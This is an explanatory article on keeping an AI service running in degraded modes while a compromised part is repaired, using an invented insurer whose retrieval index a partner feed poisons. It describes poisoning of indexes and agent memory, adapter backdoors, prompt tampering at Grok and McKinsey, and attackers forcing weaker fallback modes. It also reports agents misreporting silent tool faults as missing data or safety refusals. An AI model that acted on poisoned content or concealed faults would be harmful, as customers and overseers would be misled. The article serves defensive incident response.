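# Keeping an AI service running while a compromised component is repaired

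## How an AI service is built and what changes when a part is compromised

An AI service is software that answers questions or carries out tasks with the help of a language model. The operator combines the model with written instructions, a store of documents, connections to other programs, saved notes and filters. These parts often come from several suppliers, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. A compromised component is a part that still runs but that an attacker has altered or can control. Repairing one can take days or weeks, and the operator has to choose what the service does in the meantime. Switching everything off stops the harm but leaves customers without the service. The alternative is a degraded mode, a planned state in which the service offers fewer or weaker functions because a part is out of use.

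This example uses an invented insurer and illustrative figures. The insurer's assistant receives 1,000 questions an hour, day and night. It draws on 200,000 documents from the insurer's policy wordings, its claims handbook, and a feed from a partner company that runs a network of repair garages. About 2,000 documents change each day, a tenth of them through the partner's feed. The insurer has tuned the model to its own business, and the assistant can pay small claims without a clerk. An attacker breaks into the partner's systems and adds documents to the feed that list a firm the attacker controls as an approved garage. The insurer's staff find the documents nine days later.

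### One question through the service

A customer writes that another driver has dented her car. Which garage may repair it, and will the insurer pay?

Before sending any of this to the model, the service adds the system prompt at the front. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as which subjects the assistant may discuss and when it must pass the customer to a person. Anyone who can edit it can change every answer at once without touching the model. On 14 May 2025 someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. A question about a baseball player's salary then produced an answer about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI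 said the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

Such an edit may be easy to make. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall pointed an autonomous attack program at Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal assistant. Within two hours the program had full read and write access to the production database, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. That database also held 95 writable system prompts, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* relays CodeWall's claim that one database command in a single web request could have rewritten the prompts, with no new deployment or code change. McKinsey patched the flaws within hours and said its forensic review had found no sign that anyone unauthorized had reached client data.

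Next the service searches its retrieval index, the store from which it fetches text for the model to read before answering. Software splits each document into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It does the same with the customer's question and fetches the nearest chunks. Answering with the help of documents fetched this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Poisoning means planting data that makes a model or an index produce outputs the attacker wants. Poisoning an index lets the attacker change answers on chosen topics without affecting others, so the question about garages brings up the false listing but a question about travel cover does not. The attacker doesn't need to break into the insurer's own machines, because the planted documents arrive through the feed.

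The model now has the instructions, the chunks and the question, and composes an answer. The insurer's model consists of a base model from a supplier and an adapter, a small set of fine-tuned weights that an operator can attach to a base model or remove from it. An attacker who alters the adapter can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoor is harder to detect than a poisoned index, because a clerk who opens the false garage listing can see that it is false, but nobody can recognise a backdoor by reading a file of weights.

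To pay for the repair, the model calls a plugin, which is an outside tool or data connection. Plugins include servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. An attacker who compromises a plugin can take actions as well as influence what the model writes. For example, an altered claims plugin could redirect money or steal customer records. Even an intact plugin will pay the wrong firm if the model reads a false listing and supplies the wrong payee.

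When the conversation ends, the assistant may save a note that this customer's car is at a certain garage. Notes that an AI system stores and rereads in later sessions are called agent memory. An attacker who alters them gains persistence, and may not need to break in to do it. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes MINJA, a research attack that an ordinary user can carry out. The attacker sends harmless-looking queries that lead the agent to write malicious records into its memory. When a later user asks about the same patient or product, the agent retrieves the bad record as an example to follow. In a test on medical records, the agent then gave wrong reasons for treatment.

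The output filter comes last, checking the draft answer for things like leaked personal data before the customer sees it. An attacker who weakens the filter makes every other alteration easier to exploit. Operators usually decide in advance whether the service will fail closed if the filter goes down, refusing requests while the check is unavailable, or fail open, continuing without it. An altered filter triggers neither rule because it is still running and approving answers.

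### Broken parts and compromised parts

Engineers have long protected services against parts that break. A monitoring program sends each part a small test request every few seconds. If the part times out or returns an error, traffic automatically switches to a standby copy, a process called failover.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in US federal law, under which an incident endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of a system. Ordinary failover protects only availability. The insurer's index has lost integrity. It is up, responds in the usual time and returns well-formed documents, a few of which are false. Because no error occurs, failover does not start automatically. Switching by hand would not help much, because a standby kept in sync with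 the main index contains the same poisoned documents.

Quality tests can miss the problem too. AgentPoison, another research attack that CoSAI describes, plants records in an agent's memory or document store that the agent retrieves when a user's request contains a trigger phrase. Accuracy on ordinary queries fell by at most 1%, which someone running a routine test could easily mistake for noise. CoSAI notes that standard evaluations also fail to detect the memories MINJA plants unless the test includes the targeted queries.

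Researchers built both attacks to be stealthy, and real attackers may be clumsier. Whoever altered Grok's prompt was clumsier, because the same subject turned up in unrelated answers. Reporters soon asked about it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. A false listing that appears only for customers who need a garage would not attract that attention. Staff also cannot confirm a problem just by asking a customer's question again, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day, as Microsoft notes in its advice on AI incidents. Microsoft also warns that organizations that do not monitor for odd outputs may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

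Dwell time is the time between a compromise and its discovery. Over the insurer's nine days, the assistant answered 216,000 questions and the index received 18,000 document changes, 1,800 of them from the partner. Staff do not know at first how many answers drew on the false listings. To find out, they need traceback, which means working back from a wrong answer to the documents that caused it. Backups are also suspect, since any copy from the past nine days may contain poisoned documents. The insurer needs a known-good version, which is a saved copy of a component with evidence that it predates the compromise. A ten-day-old copy of the index qualifies, but only once staff have established when the first poisoned document arrived. Restoring it would also discard ten days of legitimate updates, including 18,000 changes from the two sources that nobody attacked.

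The damage may have spread by then. Suppose the model read the false listing, named the firm to the customer, had the plugin pay it, and saved a note that this was her garage. Cleaning the index doesn't remove the note, so the firm comes up again in her next session. If the insurer also trains its adapter on past conversations, the false information could end up in the adapter's weights. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to search other potential targets as well as the assets they know the attacker targeted. They warn that skipping this search can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere.

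Because no error triggers a switch, a person has to order it. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, and the lawyers are consulted.

### What the standard guidance covers

The guide by Nelson and colleagues, Special Publication 800-61r3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the general American reference on incident response. It divides the work into six functions. The first three are preparation. Govern covers setting policy and roles, Identify covers knowing the organization's risks, and Protect covers putting safeguards in place. The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, make up the response. Organizations use lessons from all six to keep improving.

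The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. Nelson and colleagues explain that responders then usually finished within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Customers of an AI service can wait out a short outage, but when recovery takes that long, the operator has to offer them some service in the meantime.

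Several of the guide's recommendations apply to that period. Containment means preventing an incident from expanding, and responders should consider how long each measure should last, for example hours for an emergency workaround or perhaps two weeks for a temporary one. They should weigh quick recovery against the need to investigate or to watch the attacker. They should check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and restore essential services in the appropriate order. The guide deliberately doesn't explain how to do any of this, because the details change too often and vary too much between organizations.

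CoSAI's framework (version 1.0, October 2025) supplies some of that detail for AI. It follows the NIST cycle and lists short-term containment steps for five kinds of service. The right-hand column applies those steps to the insurer.

| Kind of service | CoSAI's containment steps | Effect on the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Validate inputs, lower the temperature (the randomness of the output), filter content | Keeps answering; an altered adapter stays attached |
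| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Loses its notes on open claims |
| RAG | Quarantine the data source, validate what the search returns | Loses the partner's garage listings |
| Agent, a model that acts through tools | Disable tools, tighten authorization, check that each permission is the least necessary | Explains claims but cannot pay them |
| Agent with RAG | Combine the steps above, with a focus on interface security | Several of these losses at once |

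The steps for a model alone are the weakest. They are suited to hostile prompts but do little against altered weights. Lowering the temperature could even make the model give a planted answer more often, if that answer is already the most likely one. Rolling the model back is a stronger remedy, which CoSAI lists under containment in its executive summary and under eradication in its detailed workflow.

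Guidance differs on the order of steps. CoSAI wants forensic copies, including model weights and the state of the index, made before containment begins. Microsoft puts containment ahead of investigation and aims to reduce active harm within the first hour. Quarantine mostly reconciles the two, because it takes suspect data or components out of use but keeps them for investigation. The insurer can block the partner's feed immediately, since that destroys nothing, and copy the index before deleting anything from it. Resetting memory is riskier because a hasty reset erases the evidence of what the attacker wrote there.

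CoSAI's framework gives little guidance on what to serve during the repair. It tells organizations to "standardize fallback modes", and under recovery it lists "phased approach planning" and "alternative system activation", but it does not explain how to choose a mode or what to restore first. Its six sample playbooks have the same gap. The playbook for a poisoned index covers removing the suspect item, sending it to human reviewers and rebuilding the index, but has no step for what customers receive during the review. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), a summary of the framework, presents the choice as a series of questions about whether to roll back the model, purge the memory or rebuild the database. In a newer industry proposal on reporting, a coalition of more than 120 organizations wants participating companies to disclose certain mishaps with AI agents and preserve detailed records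 of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

On the ninth day, the insurer could quarantine the partner's 1,800 changes and serve from everything else. It could restore the ten-day-old index and lose the 18,000 changes from the two sound sources. It could take the whole index out of use and rely on closed-book answering, in which the model answers from its training alone, though without the policy wordings it may well get a policy's terms wrong. Or it could have the model abstain on repair questions, declining to answer because it lacks the information. Whatever it does about the index, it must also decide whether the plugin keeps paying claims. CoSAI's framework is compatible with all of these options and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

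## Preparing fallbacks before anything goes wrong

On the ninth day, the insurer can choose among those options only if someone built them beforehand. It can't restore a ten-day-old index if nobody saved a copy, or stop only the payments if one switch controls the whole assistant.

### Inventory and switches

CoSAI tells organizations to keep inventories of their datasets, models, prompts and dependencies, with an owner for each model in production. During an incident, the most important entries are the dependencies, which show what each part reads and where its output goes. The insurer's inventory would show the whole route the false listing could take, from the partner's feed to the saved notes and the adapter's training data, so staff would know where to search. Without it, they would probably check the index and forget the notes.

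Some components work only with specific versions of others. A saved index works only with the embedding model that produced it, because different embedding models turn the same text into different numbers. An adapter works only with the base model it was tuned on, which the supplier may retire. The insurer should save these components together in matching versions.

Each part needs its own off switch, outside the part it controls. For example, revoking the claims plugin's payment credential stops it from making payments, whatever the model writes. A line in the system prompt telling the model not to use the plugin is a poor switch, since an altered model may ignore it and an attacker who can edit the prompt can delete it.

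Engineers also have to decide what the model receives when a part is missing. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents whose tools failed silently and returned empty results. In 56.6% of cases under neutral instructions, the agents reported that there was no data and did not mention a fault. Such an agent would tell a customer with an open claim that she had none. When the system prompt stressed safety, the share of agents that presented the fault as a safety refusal rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. The study used models that are cheap to rerun, and stronger ones may do better, but a switched-off plugin should still return an explicit message that the function is unavailable.

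### Saved versions and dwell time

CoSAI recommends versioning prompts, keeping secure backups of models and embeddings, and regularly testing that the backups can be restored. Each saved version needs a date and a digital signature. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. A copy with a valid signature can still contain bad data. The index that the insurer saved on the fifth day contains the false listings, and the insurer's own software signed it, so staff still have to go by the date when choosing a copy.

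Dwell time determines how long to keep copies. Suppose the insurer saves the index every night and keeps seven copies. If an attack goes undiscovered for nine days, all seven date from after the attack. If the insurer keeps fourteen, the five that are ten to fourteen days old are clean. An operator who saves one copy a day, keeps R copies and discovers a compromise after D days has R − D clean copies, or none if D is at least R.

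Those five copies last only five days if the nightly deletion continues. If staff took a week to date the first false document, the backup schedule would already have deleted every usable copy. The order to stop deleting backups therefore comes before the investigation.

Fourteen daily copies would not go back far enough if a compromise went unnoticed for a month, so the insurer could also keep one copy a week for six months. The newest clean weekly copy might be six days older than a daily one would have been. Restoring it could therefore lose up to 12,000 more document changes, but that is still better than having no clean copy.

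Saved versions should be kept for a set number of days rather than up to a set number of versions. With a limit of three versions, the saved adapters may cover most of a year, but an engineer who edits the prompt three times in an afternoon would push out every earlier version. Prompts are small enough to keep indefinitely. The copies should be stored where the live service cannot overwrite them. At McKinsey, the prompts were in a database that the attack program could write to, so backups in the same database would have given no protection.

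### A list of degraded modes

Once the switches and copies are in place, the insurer can write down its degraded modes. Each entry lists what the assistant must not do, because a model with a missing part will often attempt the task anyway. Examples follow.

| Mode | Out of use | Still offers | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | Claims plugin | Explains cover, takes claim details for a clerk | Paying, changing a payee, promising a payment date |
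| No partner documents | Everything from the partner's feed | Answers from the policy wordings and claims handbook | Naming a garage |
| Dated index | Current index, with a saved copy in its place | Answers that state the date of the documents | Answers on terms that changed after that date; payments |
| Closed-book | The whole index | General explanations, such as what an excess is | Stating a customer's cover, limits or deadlines; payments |
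| Base model | Adapter | Answers from the index, less suited to the insurer's products | Assessing claims; payments |
| No memory | Saved notes | Other functions, once the customer repeats her details | Reading old notes, writing new ones |
| Fixed pages | Model | Prewritten pages, a claim form, a telephone number | Any answer that a model composes |

Staff can combine modes, and the prohibitions of each one then apply. With "no payments" and "no partner documents" both on, the customer with the dented car learns what her policy covers and gets the number of the claims line, which she can call to find a garage. A clerk pays her claim, so "no payments" also requires enough clerks. "Fixed pages" is suitable when a filter is compromised or when staff don't yet know which part the attacker altered.

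### The case against fallbacks

Some experienced engineers would object to most of this list. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, Jacob Gabrielson distinguishes failover, which switches to another copy, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result. He explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback.

Fallback code rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for months or years, until the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. Few tests reproduce the conditions that trigger it, such as several machines failing under load. The fallback may fail too, or spread the outage. Gabrielson also asks why the system doesn't use the fallback all the time if it is more reliable than the main mechanism.

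His example dates from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, and the database that held them couldn't keep up. Engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent results, and had the server query the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up, which took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped too, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

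Amazon prefers to make the main path more reliable or to let the calling program handle the error. It also sends services the data they need ahead of time, and it monitors retries so they don't become a rarely used mode themselves. If a second mechanism is essential, Amazon runs it in production as often as possible. Gabrielson classifies a mechanism that runs continuously alongside the main one as failover.

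Google is more willing to serve degraded results. Its *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on site reliability, lists this second among defences against overload, after load testing. For example, an overloaded search service might search only the data it holds in memory. Like Gabrielson, the chapter warns that unused code often doesn't work, and it recommends regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise the degraded mode. It also recommends an alert when too many servers enter that mode, and a quick way to turn the mode off. So both companies can accept a second mode if it is used regularly.

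### When the main path is running but untrustworthy

Both companies are writing about systems that are down or overloaded, and several of Amazon's alternatives are less useful when the main path runs but gives false answers. A more reliable index would still return the false listing, a retry would fetch it again, and the calling program would have no error to handle. Better protection against tampering would help, but the insurer doesn't control the partner's systems.

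Closed-book answering is worse than the index almost every day and better only while the index contains something false, which also answers Gabrielson's question about using the better mechanism all the time.

Shutting the assistant down is sensible for an afternoon, and an Amazon engineer might recommend it because a page with a telephone number is easy to test. Over weeks of repair, though, it would send 1,000 questions an hour to people who may not be able to answer them. Even Gabrielson accepts that an airport needs whiteboards when its display boards fail, despite the whiteboards' faults.

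A sudden surge is less of a danger for the insurer than it was in 2001, when every server switched automatically. After a compromise, a person orders the switch and can move a tenth of the traffic first and watch the results.

The objection to untested code applies in full and may be stronger here, because a hidden bug can affect more customers when a mode runs for weeks. Modes that only remove a part need the least new code. The "dated index" and "base model" modes replace the part with something else, so they need the most rehearsal.

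Two of Amazon's alternatives would suit the insurer well. It could send the assistant a short signed list of garages that staff check every week, so that answering a customer never depends on the partner's feed. New garages would take up to a week to appear. The insurer could also run 1% of questions, 240 a day, through both the main path and a degraded mode, send customers the main answer and compare the two. An index copy from two weeks earlier would not have included the attacker's firm, so the comparison might have shortened the nine days. However, most differences would be legitimate updates, and someone would have to read through them.

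### Shared parts, capacity and filters

A fallback fails with the main path if they share the compromised part. Many operators send their model traffic through a gateway, software that sits between an application and several model suppliers and reroutes requests when one supplier fails. Two suppliers behind one gateway protect the insurer against a supplier's outage but not against an attack on the gateway. Users of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, have already had to deal with such an attack. An administrator's credential that opens both the index and its backups creates the same weakness, as does a standby index that takes in the partner's feed. The switches also share a weakness if one central system holds their settings, because an attacker who controls that system controls every switch. Google warns that centralizing the settings speeds up changes but risks synchronized failure.

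Monitoring may also miss gateway faults. In *FailureAtlas*, whose catalogue has only five entries, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe conversation turns that vanished when two processes updated the same history, even though every request returned a success code. They also argue that engineers tend to design and test retry policies and rate limits for normal conditions, so these controls are likely to fail when a supplier has problems.

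Capacity is easier to measure. In *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), the same researchers moved conversations from one supplier's model to another's. One backup accepted only 15 requests a minute. With 100 conversations running at once, the rejected requests kept waiting two seconds and retrying together until the backup was unreachable and the gateway crashed. The fix was to make each request wait roughly twice as long after each failure, up to 30 seconds, plus a random amount so that requests didn't all retry at the same time. Longer waits don't add capacity, though. The insurer's 1,000 questions an hour come to nearly 17 a minute, so a backup limited to 15 would fall 100 questions further behind every hour, even without a busy period.

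An early version of the test software had a worse fault, which sent the backup model fragments of other people's conversations. At an insurer, that would be a data breach. The software preserved nearly all the context with five conversations at once, but the fault reduced this to about 28% with 100. After the repair, 744 of 750 switched conversations kept their context. A comparison system kept it in none, but Pandey and Singh had designed that system to discard the history. Both work for Metriqual, which has its own gateway. After a compromise, the operator may not want to pass on the whole history. If the assistant has already named the attacker's firm, the backup model will read that name in the history and may repeat it.

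A substitute model may also lack the usual safety filter. Microsoft runs the content filter on its Azure AI Foundry service as a separate system beside the models. Customers can configure it for certain models, and it doesn't cover the Whisper audio models. An insurer that moves to another supplier loses this filter. The filter can also fail on its own. The forum post *GPT-4 content_filter_error* includes a developer's log from January 2024 that shows an empty reply with the filter's error message, "The contents are not filtered".

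Google lists failing open among the ways to make up for a dependency that is down too often. That suits an optional feature, but a safety filter needs a stricter rule. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, fails closed by default. The insurer can do the same by showing fixed pages whenever a mode has no working filter.

### Attackers who trigger a weaker mode

If an error automatically moves a service into a weaker mode, an attacker can try to cause that error. The gateway in *ContinuityBench* switched suppliers after a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit error. Someone could flood the insurer's assistant with questions to use up its quota and push every customer onto the backup model. If the backup had no filter, every customer would then be using an unfiltered model.

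A single prompt might be enough to move one conversation to the backup. Azure's filter can report a blocked prompt as an error, and an application that treats every error as an outage would send the blocked prompt to the backup. Pandey and Singh report no such attack, but this design creates the risk of one.

People can be tricked in the same way. An attacker who knows the insurer's plan might plant an obviously false document, hoping that staff will respond by restoring last month's index, which has more generous repair limits.

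The insurer can reduce the risk with a rule that no degraded mode permits anything the full service forbids. Automatic triggers should lead only to "fixed pages", and a person should approve any move to another model or an older index. A flood could then close the assistant for a while, but for a service that pays out money, a temporary closure is better than an unapproved switch.

### Drills

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live service. Engineers therefore cause them deliberately, a practice called fault injection. Chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's work, does this in production systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate AI agents. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with hands-on drills that test containment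 and measure response times.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger experiments. They used software that could delay, drop or alter tools' replies before they reached the agents. To get a realistic mix of faults, they sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. About two-thirds of the mix consisted of explicit errors that persisted until someone fixed them, which is close to what an agent sees when an operator switches a plugin off.

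One study compared two models and three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, in 1,350 runs with and without faults. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet 88% to 97% of the faulty runs still finished, depending on model and framework. A drill that only checked whether the assistant replied would miss most of the damage. In 6% of the faulty runs, the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from a tool, though this was nearly as common without any fault. One agent converted every unit from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. An assistant that gave a claim's status from memory could be badly wrong.

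The 120-billion-parameter model handled faults no better than the 20-billion-parameter one, so using a larger model doesn't remove the need for a drill. Iannillo and colleagues tested accidental faults, not attacks, and both models came from the same family. Their results are a reason to test the insurer's own assistant, but they don't predict how it will score.

Retrieval needs separate tests. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) used a proxy, a program through which the service's calls pass, to interfere with one stage at a time. In one test it removed the chunks that contained the answer. The fault had no visible effect on some services, so a drill has to confirm that the injected fault caused a problem. The proxy could not reach retrieval that ran inside the main program, and a switch that relies on a proxy would have the same limitation.

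*RAGStress* (2026) contains 182,546 documents, including some with errors that imitate an outdated figure left in place after a policy change. The insurer can test for stale data in a similar way by restoring an old index and asking about terms that have since changed.

Average scores are a poor basis for an alarm. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced retrieved chunks at random. Raising the share of replaced chunks from 10% to 30% cut the rate at which searches found the right material from 0.711 to 0.561, with no sharp drop where an operator could set an alarm. The partner's 1,800 changes amount to at most 0.9% of the insurer's documents, and only a few are false, so the drill has to include questions about garages.

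| Weakness | Drill | The insurer fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Disable the gateway in a test copy, then order each mode | A mode meant to work without the gateway stops |
| No clean copy | Pick a date at least ten days back and restore that night's index | The copy is missing, altered or unreadable |
| Stale documents | Ask the restored index about a term that has changed | The assistant gives the old term as current |
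| Missing plugin | Switch off payments and ask for one | The assistant says it has paid, or that no claim exists |
| Too little capacity | Send a busy hour's questions through the mode | The queue keeps growing or requests retry in step |
| Missing filter | Send prompts that the normal filter blocks | Any of them gets an answer |
| Deliberate triggering | Flood a test copy until it reaches its rate limit | It moves to another model without a person's approval |

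These drills should follow the route a customer takes. Google describes an outage of its Calendar service in which engineers had done plenty of testing, but had not tested the way people actually used the service. The insurer's tester should open the public chat page, report a dented car and ask which garage may repair it.

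## Deciding what to switch off and what to keep running

### The first hour

On the morning of the ninth day, a clerk tells the duty manager that the assistant has recommended a garage the insurer never approved. The manager doesn't yet know how many documents are false, or whether the attacker reached anything beyond the partner's feed. In the next hour she has to save evidence, cut off the suspect component, clear stored answers, choose a degraded mode to run in, and record who made each decision.

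Staff preserve evidence first because some of it disappears quickly. They stop the automatic deletion of logs and backups, and take a snapshot of the index and the saved notes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, says the records investigators will need include the documents the service retrieved, every tool call with its parameters, the version of the system prompt in force, and any changes to permissions or plugins. The insurer can use these records to find out which customers heard about the attacker's garage. Many services don't have them because, as Microsoft points out, AI systems often log little by default to protect privacy. The Centre suggests keeping redacted prompts, or a hash (a short code computed from the text) with the time and the user. Redacted prompts are more useful here, because investigators can use a hash only to check whether a customer sent a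 sentence they already know.

If money may be leaving, the snapshot can wait. Revoking the claims plugin's payment credential takes seconds and erases nothing.

The manager then blocks the partner's feed and excludes the partner's documents from searches. Other incidents need different restrictions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises switching off a misused agent's tools or making them read-only, and disabling a compromised plugin immediately. In both cases staff should also replace the keys involved, since an attacker who has copied a key can keep using it after the plugin is off.

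The false garage may still appear in answers. Many services cache recent answers so they can reply to common questions without running the model again. After blocking the documents, staff copy the cache as evidence and then flush it. If they flushed it before blocking the documents, the assistant would refill it from the poisoned index. Open conversations cause a similar problem, because the model rereads the earlier messages at each turn. The simplest remedy is to end those conversations and ask the customers to start again.

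The manager combines "no payments" and "no partner documents" from the insurer's list of degraded modes, and adds "no memory" until someone has searched the saved notes for the garage's name. A colleague checks that the change has worked by opening the public chat page and asking about a dented car.

Finally, the manager records her name, the time, the evidence she had and what finding would reverse the order. Microsoft wants one person in command, who need not be the best engineer present, and considers an unnecessary alarm a minor problem compared with a late one. Over the next 24 hours, before the lasting repair, its responders widen the search to thousands of related items, using automation because people can't read that fast.

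### Why containment comes before diagnosis

A full diagnosis could take days, and the assistant answers 24,000 questions a day. The diagnosis may also narrow the causes without isolating one defect because, as Microsoft explains, bad behaviour can arise from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved text and the user's own words.

xAI faced this decision in July 2025, two months after the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt. Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X and praising Hitler. This time the company blamed its own update rather than an intruder, but it still had to decide what to switch off. According to the company's statement, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and immediately began investigating.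 The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the switch-off at about 3 p.m.

xAI shut down only part of Grok. The company restricted the chatbot to generating images instead of text replies, according to Information Age's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok later stopped producing images too. Users could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

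xAI was sensible to separate public replies from private chats. A public reply reaches many readers and can hurt someone who never used the service. In one thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and tagged an account that, as far as NPR could tell, had nothing to do with her. Allowing images was riskier, since a picture can carry the same message as a sentence. The main fault was the delay, because xAI could have paused public replies in the morning and investigated with the bot offline.

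Pausing public replies was right whichever instructions had caused the behaviour, so xAI didn't need to know the cause first. NPR linked the behaviour to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That instruction was added over the weekend and removed on the Tuesday. In a statement late on Friday, xAI blamed different, outdated instructions that the Monday night update had brought back.

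Acting on a guess is reasonable only if staff can undo the action when the guess is wrong. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises, "Containment should be reversible." Excluding the partner's documents from searches, instead of deleting them, lets the insurer restore them within minutes if the garage turns out to be genuine and merely new.

### Putting a value on each mode

A rough calculation helps the manager compare modes. The value of one hour in mode m is

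U(m) = N[s(b − rh) − (1 − s)c]

N is the number of requests an hour, and s is the share of them that the mode serves. An answer brings an average benefit b. There is a chance r that the attacker has corrupted it, in which case it does harm h. Turning a customer away costs c. For the insurer, N = 1,000, b = 2 euros, c = 1 euro and h = 500 euros. These figures and the rates below are illustrative.

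| Mode | Share served (s) | Corrupted answers (r) | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 1 | 2% | −8,000 euros |
| Reduced service | 0.7 | 0.05% | +925 euros |
| Shutdown | 0 | None | −1,000 euros |

In full service, 1,000 answers bring 2,000 euros of benefit, but 20 of them are corrupted and do 10,000 euros of harm. The reduced service brings 1,400 euros of benefit from 700 answers, but loses 175 euros to corrupted answers and 300 euros by turning away 300 customers.

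Shutdown is worth −Nc. Subtracting that from U(m) leaves Ns(b + c − rh), so a mode beats shutdown only if its r is below (b + c)/h, which is 3/500, or 0.6%. This limit doesn't depend on s, so it is the same for full service as for a mode that serves only a few requests. To beat the reduced service as well, full service would need r below 0.215%.

The 2% average is misleading, though, because nearly all the corrupted answers are to repair questions. Suppose the reduced mode refuses only the 300 repair questions and answers the other 700 as before. Those 700 answers include 0.35 corrupted ones an hour, which is a twelfth of the limit. Answering the repair questions too would add the remaining 19.65, a rate of 6.55% for those questions and about eleven times the limit. A single decision for the whole service would therefore either expose the repair customers to fraud or turn the others away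 for no good reason.

The insurer should decide for each function separately. In payments, a corrupted instruction that changes a payee could misdirect a whole run of payments, so suppose h is 50,000 euros. With the same b and c, the limit falls to 0.006%. Even the reduced service's 0.05% is about eight times the limit.

| Function | Harm of a corrupted answer (h) | Keep running only if r is below | Decision on the ninth day |
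|---|---|---|---|
| Giving opening hours | 10 euros | 30% | Keep |
| Explaining cover | 500 euros | 0.6% | Keep, using the policy wordings |
| Naming a garage | 500 euros | 0.6% | Switch off |
| Paying a claim | 50,000 euros | 0.006% | Switch off and send to a clerk |

The manager can use the same numbers to work out how sure she has to be before she switches to the reduced mode. If the alarm is false and r is zero, full service is worth 2,000 euros an hour and the reduced mode 1,100, so switching unnecessarily costs 900 euros an hour. If the alarm is true, switching gains 8,925. Switching is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a real compromise exceeds 900/9,825, or about 9%. Having a reduced mode ready lets her act on much weaker evidence than if her only alternative to full service were a complete shutdown, for which the chance would have to exceed 30%.

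### When the numbers are missing or wrong

In the first hour nobody knows r, the share of answers that are corrupted, but staff can estimate it by checking a random sample of recent answers. If a sample of n answers contains no corrupted ones, r is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a statistical rule of thumb. Showing that r is under 0.6% takes 500 clean answers, which ten clerks could read in 50 minutes at one answer a minute each. Showing that fewer than 0.006% of payments are corrupted would take a clean sample of 50,000, so sampling can't show on the first day that the claims plugin is safe enough to keep running.

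The rule also assumes that r is stable and that clerks can recognise a bad answer. A backdoor violates the first assumption, because the attacker decides how often to send the trigger. A clean sample is then little reassurance, so the manager should use the worst rate she can't rule out.

Some harm can't sensibly be given a price. If the assistant leaks a customer's medical file, for example, compensation won't make the file private again. Microsoft notes that inaccurate medical information is more severe than inaccurate trivia from the same model, and that a severity framework can guide judgement but not replace it. *Manage*, part of the playbook for NIST's AI risk framework, lists physical safety among the risks to prioritize. For irreversible harm, a fixed rule is better than a calculation of average harm. Under that rule, the function stays off until staff have evidence that the parts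 it depends on are clean.

The value of h has to include everyone's losses, though the insurer may be tempted to count only its own. Suppose customers and honest garages bear 450 of the 500 euros. If the insurer enters h = 50, full service at r = 2% appears to be worth +1,000 euros an hour instead of −8,000, and the limit for closing rises from 0.6% to 6%, even though the attack is just as harmful.

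The insurer's customers can telephone or wait, so c is small. But closing a line that tells callers whether to go to hospital could endanger people. If c is 1,000 euros and h is still 500, the limit exceeds 100%, so under the formula the line would stay open even if the attacker had corrupted every answer. The result is absurd because h is set too low. A caller who gets a corrupted answer also goes without help, so h must include the lost benefit b, the cost c of going without, and any further damage d. The limit then becomes (b + c)/(b + c + d), which is 50% if b + c and d are each 1,000 euros.

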